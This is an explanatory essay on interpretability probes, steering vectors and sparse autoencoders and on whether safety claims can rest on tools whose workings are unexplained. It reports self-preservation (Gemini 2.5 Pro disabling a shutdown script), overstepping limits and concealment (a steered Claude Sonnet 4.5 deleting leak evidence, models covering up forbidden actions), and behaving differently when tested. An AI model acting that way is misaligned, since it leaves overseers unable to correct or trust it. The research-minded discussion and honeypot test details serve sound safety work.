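# How much AI safety should rely on interpretability tools that work for unexplained reasons

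## Three tools, and what an explanation of them would add

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between a question and an answer, based on the numbers that the neural network computes along the way. Its best-known tools are probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to detect or alter properties such as dishonesty, the tendency to refuse requests, or the recognition of a test. These tools often work, although nobody can fully explain why, and developers use them on their strongest models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, for example, researchers applied a steering vector that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites this as a case where an intervention was useful for safety without a full account of its mechanism.

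People disagree about how much a safety claim should rest on a tool that works for unexplained reasons. The question is difficult partly because "knowing why it works" can mean several things, and partly because the tools are used to support claims of very different strength.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, every layer computes two corrections and adds them to the list:

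new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the list at one position. The running total is called the residual stream, and the list at one layer for one token is called an activation. An activation of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space.

Anyone who has the model's weights can record every activation exactly and overwrite it while the model runs. Researchers can do nothing comparable with biological brains. Because the model's layers work by adding lists of numbers, a researcher who adds another list from outside is performing the same kind of operation.

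Single entries of the list rarely have a clear meaning, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many entries. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a property such as "this statement is false" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If so, how far an activation extends along the direction measures the property, and adding more of the direction strengthens it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some properties have such directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do.

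### The tools and their formulas

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation *x* and computes a score:

score = w·x + b

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *x*, and *w·x* is the sum of the products. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the property as present. To find *w* and *b*, researchers collect examples labelled +1 (say, dishonest) or −1 (honest), run the model on them, and record the activations. They then choose the *w* and *b* that minimize the average of log(1 + e^(−label × score)), called the loss. For a dishonest example, a score of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a score of −2 gives a loss of 2.13, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The language model's own weights do not change. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which presents probes for sabotage and deception, fits a separate linear probe at each of six layers, from 30 to 90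 percent of the way through the model.

A steering vector changes activations. In the most common recipe, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average activation from the other:

v = mean activation on set A − mean activation on set B

While the model generates text, researchers replace *x* with *x + αv*, where *α* sets the strength and sign of the change. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice of computing a candidate vector for each layer and token position, then picking one. This search favours vectors that happen to do well on the prompts used to choose them, so the chosen vector needs to be tested on new prompts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a careful set-up. It splits 100 items into a training half and a test half, takes the vector at layer 40, and adds it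 at every token position. The model always picks its most probable next token, so sampling adds no randomness to the output, and a run at *α* = 0 shows whether anything other than the vector has changed.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns *x* into a list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each coefficient by its dictionary direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises

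‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many or large coefficients, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, people or another language model look at the texts on which a coefficient is high, guess what they have in common, and choose a name such as "flattery". An SAE direction can then do the job of either of the other tools, with its coefficient acting as a detector or the direction itself as a steering vector.

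### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries, averaging (1, 1) on honest answers and (3, 2) on dishonest ones. The difference is *v* = (2, 1).

To classify with *v*, we set *w = v* and choose *b* = −5.5 so that the midpoint between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores zero. A new activation (2.5, 2) scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 − 5.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so the probe flags it as dishonest. Subtracting *v* once steers the activation to (0.5, 1) and lowers its score to −3.5, which is well below zero, so the probe classifies it as honest.

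Subtracting *v* always lowers the score by *v·v* = 5, even in a model whose later layers ignore that direction. So we can tell whether subtracting *v* made the model's answers more honest only from the text it then writes.

The averages alone do not determine which probe is best, either. Suppose that within each class the first entry has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, with no correlation between them. The best linear probe then gives less weight to the noisier first entry by dividing each component of the difference by that entry's variance, which gives *w* = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1). If both classes follow a normal distribution and are equally common, this probe classifies 76 percent of activations correctly, against 73 percent for a probe that uses *v* itself. The two probes also classify some activations differently. With the threshold at the same midpoint, *v* flags the activation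 (3.5, 0.5) and the better probe does not.

In general notation, the better probe is *w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of the averages and Σ is the covariance within the classes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this formula to explain why the best direction for detecting a property and the best direction for changing it can differ. The probe is adjusted to suppress noise, so it can point away from Δμ, the direction along which the classes actually differ. Any large enough push will change something, so the paper compares steering vectors by scaling each push to move the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences by the same amount. This does not guarantee that the pushes disturb the task equally.

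The same plane can show what a sparse autoencoder does. If its dictionary holds three directions of length one, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.6, 0.8), it can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) perfectly in two ways, as 3 units of the first plus 4 of the second or as 5 units of the diagonal. The penalty is lower for the diagonal, because 5 is less than 3 + 4. The formula doesn't show whether the model treats (3, 4) as one thing or as two.

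Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so steering along one can change the readings on the others. For example, steering one unit along (0.6, 0.8) raises the reading on (1, 0) by 0.6 and on (0, 1) by 0.8. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a counterexample of this form to argue against the idea that steering can control each concept independently. If real models represent more features in an activation than it has dimensions, as many researchers suspect, the same interference should be common in them.

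### Reading and changing are separate claims

Evidence that a probe can detect dishonesty from a direction is weak evidence that the model's behaviour depends on that direction, and vice versa. For example, a model can carry information that no later step uses.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a published truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features, then tested which of these the model also relied on. The features' rankings by closeness to the probe and by effect on the model overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that the probe shared with the model flipped up to 27 percent of outputs, while removing an equal amount of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and random features 1 percent. Removing the probe-only features did change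 the probe's score, so a researcher who watched only that score would have thought them important. The study covers one probe on one model, and it depends on sparse autoencoder features, which are themselves open to doubt.

Small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets are a cleaner case, because researchers can compute the true mechanism. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) finds that probes can recover the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets. Erasing the directions those probes identify has almost no effect on performance, but performance collapses when attention to the most recent unclosed bracket is blocked.

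*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models trained to count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some parts of the middle layers, yet replacing the activations there with those from another image flipped the model's answer. In the last layer, probes recovered the count well from the activations for the parts of the image that held the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer.

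A null result from erasing a direction also needs careful interpretation, because a model may hold the same information in several places. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for deception, removed the direction it found, and repeated this on what was left. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in larger models with 7 and 14 billion. It is therefore misleading to speak of "the deception direction" in these models, since deleting the one a probe finds may leave dozens of others intact.

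### What it can mean to know why a tool works

Explaining why a tool works can mean giving a reason to expect that this way of fitting a probe or averaging activations recovers the property it is supposed to find. It can also mean identifying which of the model's computations put the information in the activations and which later ones depend on it. Sometimes people asking for an explanation want to know when the tool will fail.

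Any of these can be present without the others. An engineer may learn from experience that a probe goes wrong on legal documents without knowing why. A detailed account of a mechanism in one model may give no guidance about that model's successor. For safety, an explanation of a tool has to account for its right answers in a way that also predicts where it will go wrong.

The statistics of training a probe are well understood. With enough labelled examples, a classifier that makes few errors on them will also make few errors on new examples from the same source. This explains the probe's accuracy but not which property it detects. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily pick up a spurious correlation. If every dishonest example in the training set is also an example of role-play,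 a probe that detects role-play will appear to detect dishonesty. Such a probe will predictably fail on inputs where the two properties don't occur together, but people usually learn late which property it was detecting. The mechanism in the model is unknown unless somebody has intervened on the model to look for it.

Steering by a difference of averages has a simple rationale. Subtracting the averages cancels what the two sets of prompts share and leaves what distinguishes them. If only the wanted property distinguishes them, and the property has a direction at all, then *v* is that direction. If the honest prompts are also longer and more polite, *v* contains length and politeness too. A change in behaviour is evidence that *v* has a causal influence on the model, but Barez and colleagues point out that successful steering may affect several features at once, or may produce the desired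 behaviour through an unintended pathway. There is also a candidate theory of where steering will fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* ties the reliability of steering to how far the linear representation hypothesis holds, and adds that a partial fit is often enough.

Of the three tools, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the least well-explained procedure. Mathematicians have worked out the conditions under which sparse coding recovers a unique true dictionary, but language model activations probably violate them. On the mechanism, Sharkey and colleagues note that an SAE decomposes activations, which are the inputs and outputs of the model's computations, but does not describe the computations themselves. Researchers have catalogued several typical SAE failures and can test for some of them.

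Both surveys show that the main evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, in its weak form, is the success of these same tools. The hypothesis could answer all these questions at once by explaining why the tools work, but that explanation adds no confidence until it predicts something further, such as a failure that nobody had yet observed.

It also has rivals. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that probes use activations to read statistics of the model's distribution over possible answers, and that steering vectors reshape that distribution, without either tool working on concepts like truth. On this account, a direction seems to stand for a concept only to the extent that human labels match how the model's answers group together. Both accounts fit the tools' ordinary successes, but they would differ about cases where the labels no longer match those groups,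 which are the cases an overseer would most want to know about.

### What the tools are asked to support

A tool's track record is its results in tests and in use, without any explanation of those results. Warrant is the justification that evidence gives for believing a claim. The same track record can give ample warrant for a modest claim but almost none for an ambitious one.

The most modest claim is that a given output is suspect and deserves a second look. Correlation can be enough to support this. Sharkey and colleagues observe that it may be hard to distinguish features that only recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but that a detector that flags both will still help catch the mechanisms. Barez and colleagues also accept early detection and triage as proper uses of probes, but consider it improper to judge a model's alignment or safety from probing results.

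Showing that an intervention changes behaviour requires running the model with and without it, comparing its effect with that of a random intervention, and checking what else changed. An experimenter can do all this without knowing anything about the mechanism. The result covers the prompts tested and similar ones.

The claim that a model has no hidden aim is much broader, because it covers everything the model might do and everything inside it that might lead there. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an analysis covers 30 percent of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70 percent. They advise researchers to report what they searched, for instance that they found no such circuit among the 10 percent of components with the highest scores, rather than claim that none exists. A direct track record is also hard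 to build, because nobody has a collection of models known to have developed hidden aims on their own. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal they cannot test directly. For example, they may train a model to have a secret aim and see whether investigators who do not know the aim can uncover it.

Researchers disagree about what justifies relying on tools that work for unexplained reasons. Pragmatists think success on well-chosen proxy tasks is enough for many uses, whether or not anyone can explain it. Those who want an explanation argue that tests can't provide assurance about situations they left out, and that only understanding the mechanism can rule out failures there. Others put stricter validation ahead of both, especially fair baselines (simpler or random methods that a tool must beat), proper controls, and trials under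 changed conditions.

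## The case for relying on tools that pass practical tests

The best-known defence of the pragmatic view comes from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out from the weights the whole algorithm that a network has learned. In December 2025 it announced that it had dropped this as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that progress, including their own, had disappointed them, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Models had also become more worth studying, because some now recognise when they are being tested or show hints of scheming, which earlier models did not, so researchers can experiment on the real behaviour.

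Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has some understandable structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability research has made progress on the structure but very little on the heuristics. They accept methods that leave the heuristics unexplained, as long as the methods are demonstrably useful. They still consider reverse-engineering one of several approaches worth trying, but would also judge it by whether it is demonstrably useful.

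This is advice about where to spend research effort, but it is relevant to reliance because it includes the view that success on a well-chosen task is better evidence that a tool works than a satisfying explanation of how it works.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Nanda and colleagues pair each distant goal, which they call a North Star, with a proxy task. One North Star is for models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Its proxy task is to take a current model that behaves differently in tests and suppress the difference. A proxy is good enough if success on it would make the researchers more confident of reaching the North Star.

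They adopted this rule partly because months of their own work on reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had taught them little about what the tool could do. They also want results stated in terms of behaviour. For example, they value finding that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model commits blackmail. They consider it weaker evidence to find that an SAE feature affects the model and activates on texts that seem to be about tests.

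Proxy tasks can also test understanding, if the task is to make a prediction that could fail. For example, if a single direction controls a model's refusals, then deleting that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can check this.

The team first tries the methods that take the least effort, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), and using probes and steering. Its example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had been warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown before it finished the series. In some runs it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

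Gemini's chain of thought suggested that this behaviour, which looks like self-preservation, came from conflicting instructions. The model could not follow both, and it sometimes prioritised the maths. When the researchers added a sentence saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. They ended their investigation there, without examining any activations. However, Palisade, a research group that studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that sentence, so the diagnosis was good for the model the team tested but incomplete for others.

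Nanda and colleagues say they no longer think that methods for examining a model's internals are inherently more rigorous than methods for examining its output. Either kind can mislead, because a chain of thought may leave out what drove the answer, and a probe may detect information that the model never uses. They think rigour comes from trying to refute a hypothesis and from combining different sorts of evidence.

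### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Their main example comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which offer a model the chance to do something wrong for its own benefit and apparently get away with it. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the release, the model never took the bad action, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in about 11 percent of scenarios. But in more than 80 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so its perfect score could reflect good conduct, recognition of the test, or both.

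To separate the two, the researchers collected 14 vectors that they suspected of representing awareness of being tested. Four came from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with the same sentence using "real" instead of "fictional". Another contrasted an AI undergoing a simulated test with an AI talking to a user. For each pair, they applied the difference-of-averages recipe with one prompt on each side, using the activation at each prompt's last token.

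The other ten vectors were SAE features. Four of these, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content", had become more active on misalignment tests as training progressed. The researchers found the remaining six less systematically, such as by looking at which features were active when the model said it was in a test.

They then subtracted each vector at every token position while the model responded. A weak push had no visible effect and a strong one produced gibberish, so they adjusted the strength by hand and used a classifier to discard garbled responses. Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Some also led it to misbehave, though the effect depended heavily on the set of scenarios:

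| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, company emails showed that the AI had been leaking proprietary techniques to students and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete anything and promised to be open about what had happened. With one of the vectors subtracted, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

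Nanda and colleagues draw several lessons from the case. The intervention helped with an actual audit even though the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. The most effective vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite years of work on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were still useful for showing which features had grown during training. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the best available stand-ins for future models that will be better at recognising tests.

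### Did steering reveal the misbehaviour or cause it?

Subtracting a vector changes the model, so the steered model might misbehave in ways the original never would. The simplest worry is that any strong enough steering makes a model behave badly. Anthropic checked this by subtracting ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the ten it had selected. Subtracting the random features reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence against the worry for the selected SAE features, but weaker evidence for the vectors made from pairs of prompts, because those varied in size and the random features did not match them in size.

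A second worry is that a vector may combine two things. Suppose that

v = a + e

where *a* represents awareness of being tested and *e* represents a disposition to act ethically. Subtracting *v* removes both. Misbehaviour would then rise even if awareness of the test had nothing to do with the model's good conduct. Anthropic says that it can't definitively rule this out. It considers it less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the SAE features aren't about ethics. That is an argument from what the vectors seem to mean, and a difference between two activations can easily contain something that nobody intended to put there.

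Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the example with the deleted files, the steered model did not discuss the deletion. Anthropic notes that such silence is unusual when unsteered models misbehave in these scenarios. The steered model may have been taking every available action without thinking about any of them.

Researchers can test these possibilities without explaining the mechanism. If awareness of being tested restrains a model in ordinary use, unsteered responses should be misaligned less often when the relevant features are more active. Anthropic checked this in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version almost always mentioned the test. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance, and they accounted for a small part of the variation.

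A vector that simply injected bad behaviour would probably also have done so in the financial crimes scenarios, and none did. A vector could still weaken ethical restraint, since weaker restraint might change behaviour only where the incentive to misbehave is strong.

The most direct check uses models whose behaviour outside tests is known in advance. Tim Hua, an outside researcher who commented on the system card, and his colleagues trained models to act one way in tests and another in deployment. They could then steer such a model to show its deployment behaviour on prompts that would normally trigger its test behaviour, and vice versa. Steering therefore does reveal how those models act in deployment. But the researchers had trained that difference in, and one that arises on its own may have a messier representation.

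How researchers choose the vector also matters. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering, told Nanda and colleagues that researchers should look for vectors that suppress awareness and only then measure the rate of misbehaviour, because optimising for misbehaviour would favour vectors that cause it directly. The published experiment did not fully meet this standard, since the researchers tuned the steering strength to get the largest observable effects short of serious degradation.

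Nanda and colleagues write that the steering revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8 percent, but that was the highest result from 14 vectors, and most of the others gave between 0 and 5 percent. If eight bad actions were scattered at random over 100 steered and 100 unsteered responses, all eight would land among the steered ones only about once in 300 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the 8 percent result taken by itself. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the model scored zero partly because it recognized the tests. It does not show how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave when it believed a situation was real.

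Anthropic's own conclusions are closer to this view. Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on awareness of being tested, that Anthropic doesn't understand the mechanism, and that the result strongly indicates a need for more realistic tests. It adds that the effect need not involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles. Even with the most effective vector applied, Sonnet 4.5 behaved slightly better than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

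When Anthropic repeated the exercise on the later Claude Opus 4.5, steering again made the model talk less about tests, but Hua points out that it had little effect on misalignment. He guesses that changes in training had made this model's good behaviour depend less on the thought that it was being tested. Alternatively, the vectors may have suppressed only the remarks and left some unspoken awareness. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the rate of misbehaviour alone can't distinguish them.

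### Complex systems studied from the top down

Nanda and colleagues gave up on complete reverse-engineering because progress was slow. Seven months earlier, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had reached a similar position by arguing that complete reverse-engineering was probably impossible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they describe neural networks as complex systems, in which a huge number of components interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole is not apparent from any single component. Meteorologists do not forecast weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists do not explain decisions by adding up the contributions of neurons.

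They also argue that a short explanation can't fully capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If an explanation that short were complete, researchers should be able to build a far smaller model that did the same job. They can summarise the main patterns, but a summary leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

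Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons. In this approach, called representation engineering, researchers identify directions in the activity that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack, and has removed knowledge with dangerous uses, without an explanation of the underlying circuits. In further support, they note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than their organisation.

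The argument about size is a persuasive reason to doubt that a whole model has a short, complete explanation. It is much weaker against explanations of a single behaviour, which might be compact even if an explanation of the whole model is not. It also counts against the proposed alternative, because a direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit diagram and so should lose even more of the unusual cases. The comparison with meteorology does not favour doing without explanations either. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they have equations for the motion of air that help them judge when a forecast is likely to fail, whereas representation engineering has no comparable theory at the level of representations.

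The two arguments for pragmatism lead to somewhat different conclusions about ambitious reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues would be delighted if a complex method from it verifiably worked, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce its funding and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was for years the most prominent advocate of the ambitious programme, which aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes model cognition at other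 levels of abstraction.

Lindsey argues mainly from need. Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in the world, for example by directing cyber exploits at real people and systems and by trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, and interpretability is a natural way to find out. Lindsey's other pressing reason is that reading a model's output is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey adds that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

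This complicates the DeepMind team's advice to try the simplest method first. In 2025 the team found reading the chain of thought very effective and often started there. The advice is still sensible, but reading the chain of thought now misses more. The decline also removes a check on tools that examine a model's internals, because a probe that flags deception is more credible when the written reasoning also mentions a plan to deceive, and vice versa. As models write less down, developers will rely more on probes and steering vectors but have fewer independent ways to confirm their results.

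*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of a language model that are trained together. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the text indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than with the alternatives.

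The training directly rewards passages only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being faithful to what the model computes. Because a language model writes the passages, they may include plausible details that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this by checking their audit findings with independent methods.

### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

Performance on a proxy task can improve without bringing the underlying goal any closer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. Nanda and colleagues give an example that counts against their own position. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every case of strategic deception. This can happen even to careful researchers, because if they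 try many detectors and keep the best scorers, they will tend to keep those that exploit peculiarities of the benchmark.

A good proxy can also become unreliable. When models talk about being tested, researchers can easily measure evaluation awareness by counting the remarks. If a later model recognised tests equally well but never mentioned them, the count would fall and the tool would appear to have succeeded.

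Another objection to judging interpretability tools only by results is that much of their value may lie in what they teach about the model. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources. If researchers judge this work only by whether a metric improved, it has to compete with simpler methods that don't require those resources, and they will tend to drop research that yields understanding but no immediate gain. They might then end up with tools that improve the metric less than plain engineering does and explain nothing either. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this objection by accepting a successful prediction as a proxy task when the aim is understanding. They also concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to pursue it.

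Several precautions have been proposed against Goodhart's law. Researchers should regularly look for ways their proxy could diverge from the goal, test it on different data, and replace it when it no longer tracks the goal. They should be wary of small or artificial models, whose quirks may not carry over. Sometimes they can build a future difficulty into the task. For instance, letting only a weaker model see the outputs imitates people overseeing a system more capable than themselves. When today's models offer no reasonable stand-in for a future problem, researchers should usually wait.

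The team applies some of this scrutiny to examples it likes. It praises an experiment in which blinded researchers looked for a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, but notes that the researchers had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents. A clever text search could find those documents, and it is unclear whether such a search would work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

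These precautions catch the failures that people think to look for. They are most dependable when the model in use resembles the one tested and when mistakes are found soon enough to correct the proxy. Both conditions might fail for a future model that conceals its aims. Researchers would then have to judge, before they had any results from the new model, whether an old proxy still tracked the goal. To do that, they would need some idea of why the tool had worked.

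## The case for requiring an explanation of why a tool works

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks that developers will need to know why their tools work once future models differ enough from the ones they tested. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay from December 2025, Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. The part about reliance comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

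1. The AI systems that matter most for safety will probably be very different from current models.
2. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it might suddenly stop working.
3. People who know why it works have a better idea of which changes would break it, so they are more likely to keep it working or to see the failure coming.
4. Researchers should therefore pursue understanding even when less ambitious methods pay off sooner.

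Gao compares an unexplained fix to repairing broken software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it runs again.

The second premise is too strong as a general claim. Developers can refit a probe on every new model and test it again, and success on many successive models would be some evidence about the next one. But retesting gives a warning only if failures are visible. Unlike a broken spam filter, which lets through spam that people can see, a deception detector may stop working without people seeing anything unusual. The premise is therefore most convincing for the failures that matter most to safety.

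Whether the third premise holds depends on what the explanation covers. Suppose a deception probe works because the model compares what it represents as true with what it is about to write, and the probe reads the result at layer 40. Developers who know this will recheck the probe if a new training method changes how the model plans its answers. Knowing which training examples made the probe accurate would not help them in the same way.

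Gao also argues that understanding can help distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, for example about whether a model is scheming. The steering test on Claude Opus 4.5 left this kind of ambiguity, because the vectors could have removed the model's awareness of being tested or only stopped the model from mentioning it.

A reader replying to Gao also argues that if developers use a tool's signal to train a model, they give the model an incentive to hide whatever the tool detects. Developers who understood the problem could correct its cause instead, and the reader suggests that their signal might also be harder to evade.

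### Understanding how the whole system is organised

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the limits of testing. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all. They argue that predicting its behaviour on new inputs requires knowing its functional organisation, meaning what its components do and how they work together. Methods that explain one output at a time do not provide this knowledge.

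One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests gave no reason to expect this. A method that highlights the important parts of an image would have pointed to the label without explaining why it influenced CLIP more than the apple did. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

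Kästner and Crook's main case study is research on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the network detects curves, through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They then used their explanation to set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence for the explanation because a mistaken one would probably have produced a circuit that behaved differently.

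Neither example comes close to explaining a whole system. Kästner and Crook accept that an explanation can be useful without covering every parameter, and that this research may be worth the resources it takes only when the stakes are high. Their examples support the more limited claim that understanding an important part of a model can reveal failures that ordinary tests miss.

The argument also assumes that explanations exist for people to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. Both forms could be false if models rely on "alien concepts" that nobody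 can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave arguments for the principle to future work. If even the weak form is false, requiring developers to explain why their tools work could rule out useful tools without giving developers anything better.

Some supporters of this research also concede that it has contributed little to safety so far. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that AI needs deep causal theories, much as structural engineers need models of wind. But Potts attributes most safety gains up to August 2025 to behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. For example, when GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem without any publicly known analysis of the model's internals. If responsible for assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial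 testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

### What counts as understanding

Researchers who want explanations need a way to tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match, meaning that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the model's on a given set of inputs.

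*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a tool can reproduce a model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model computes them. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute network that researchers train to reproduce parts of a model's computation using more interpretable features. In a toy model whose true mechanism was known, the substitute could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. If the model computes B from A and then C from B, the substitute might compute C directly from A. The outputs would match, but the substitute would wrongly predict that changing B has no effect on C.

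Gao proposes two kinds of test. In one, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is good, the model should perform about as well as before.

The other concerns circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a task. Researchers test them by ablation, which means overwriting a component's activation, often with its average value. A circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task after they ablate everything else, and necessary if performance collapses after they ablate only the circuit.

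A stricter method, causal scrubbing, tests whether each part of the circuit represents what researchers think it does. For instance, if a neuron registers only whether a string began with a single or double quotation mark, researchers should be able to replace its activation with one from any other string that began with the same mark without hurting the model's performance. Gao admits that every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics the field can devise, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

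### Sparse circuits

OpenAI's work on sparse circuits is one of the most developed attempts to meet these standards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron has few connections as a result, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many components.

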